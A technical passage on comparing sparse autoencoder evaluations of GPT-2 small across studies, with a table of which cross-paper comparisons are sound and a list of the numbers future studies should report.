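An evaluator has to restore the length and element mean of each vector before putting the reconstructions from OpenAI's SAE back into the language model. Taking these values from the original activation gives OpenAI's SAE two exact numbers per token that an SAE trained on raw activations has to reconstruct. This advantage could be large on the first token, where the length is unusual and errors do the most harm to predictions.

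Loss is therefore the easier vertical axis to compare. The fixed-penalty SAE raises the loss by about 0.20 nats, and the widest related SAE, with 98,304 latents, raises it by about 0.16. OpenAI's SAEs with 131,072 latents raise it by on the order of 0.1. This ranking is plausible, since TopK usually does better and OpenAI trained for much longer. But OpenAI used contexts half as long, and its SAEs are probably one block later. Correcting for those differences requires rerunning GPT-2 small with each SAE in place.

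OpenAI, Bloom, and Choi and colleagues have all released the SAE weights for such a test, and the fixed-penalty series is available on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents. However, none of the five studies evaluates the OpenAI and Bloom SAEs on the same text. The closest to a common re-evaluation seems to be the check in the comments on Bloom's post.

### Which existing comparisons hold

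| Comparison | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven methods in the matched 2026 comparison | Sound | Same text, layer, widths and token budget |
| Switch, TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs in the 2024 Switch experiments | Sound | Same layer, text and measures |
| TopK against ReLU in the OpenAI sweep | Sound | Same inputs and thoroughly tuned ReLU baselines |
| Widths within the fixed-penalty series | Sound for that training recipe | L0 varies a little, and wide SAEs may be undertrained |
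| Width exponents from different studies | Partly convertible | Units cancel, but L0, layer and training length differ |
| Increase in loss across studies of layer 8 | Partly convertible | Needs the clean and ablated losses |
| Mean densities across studies | Partly convertible | L0 / $n$ is exact, but L0 depends on text and context length |
| Bloom's variance explained against that of the Switch experiments | Not comparable | Probably different weighting of first tokens |
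| Raw MSE against OpenAI's normalised MSE | Not comparable | Needs both SAEs run on the same activations |
| Values of λ from different codebases | Not comparable as printed | Hidden scale factors of 768 or more |

Width exponents are easier to compare across papers than error levels because dividing every error by the same variance shifts a line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. The OpenAI sweep gives −0.26 for GPT-2 small and the matched comparison gives about −0.23. In the fixed-penalty series, the slope flattens from −0.29 to −0.09. Units can't explain that difference, so it must come from the training recipe, the range of widths or the inputs.

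Comparisons within one study can still be unfair. In the OpenAI sweep, for example, the learning rates for Gated SAEs may have been too low. But readers can look for such faults in a single paper's description of its experiments.

### What a new curve should report

A new study could avoid most of these problems with a short description and a few numbers. The description should give:

- the exact place in the network, including the number of blocks before it, and any rescaling of the activations
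- the evaluation text, the number of tokens, and the context lengths used for training and evaluation
- whether the averages include first tokens and padding.

A study needs to report three numbers only once for the whole evaluation: the variance of the activations summed over all 768 elements, the language model's clean loss, and its loss when zeros replace the activation. For each SAE, it also needs to report the width, L0, the summed squared error, and the loss with reconstructions in place. Readers can then calculate normalised MSE, variance explained, the change in cross-entropy, loss recovered and mean density.

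A study should report the variance and the squared error both with and without first tokens. If the evaluation contexts are longer than the training contexts, it should also report L0, error and loss separately for the positions that the SAE saw in training. A density histogram should come with the number of tokens used to compute it and the number of latents that never fired on them. The number of tokens matters because rare latents can look dead in a small sample. The reader who checked Bloom's SAEs counted live latents on 8,192 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.
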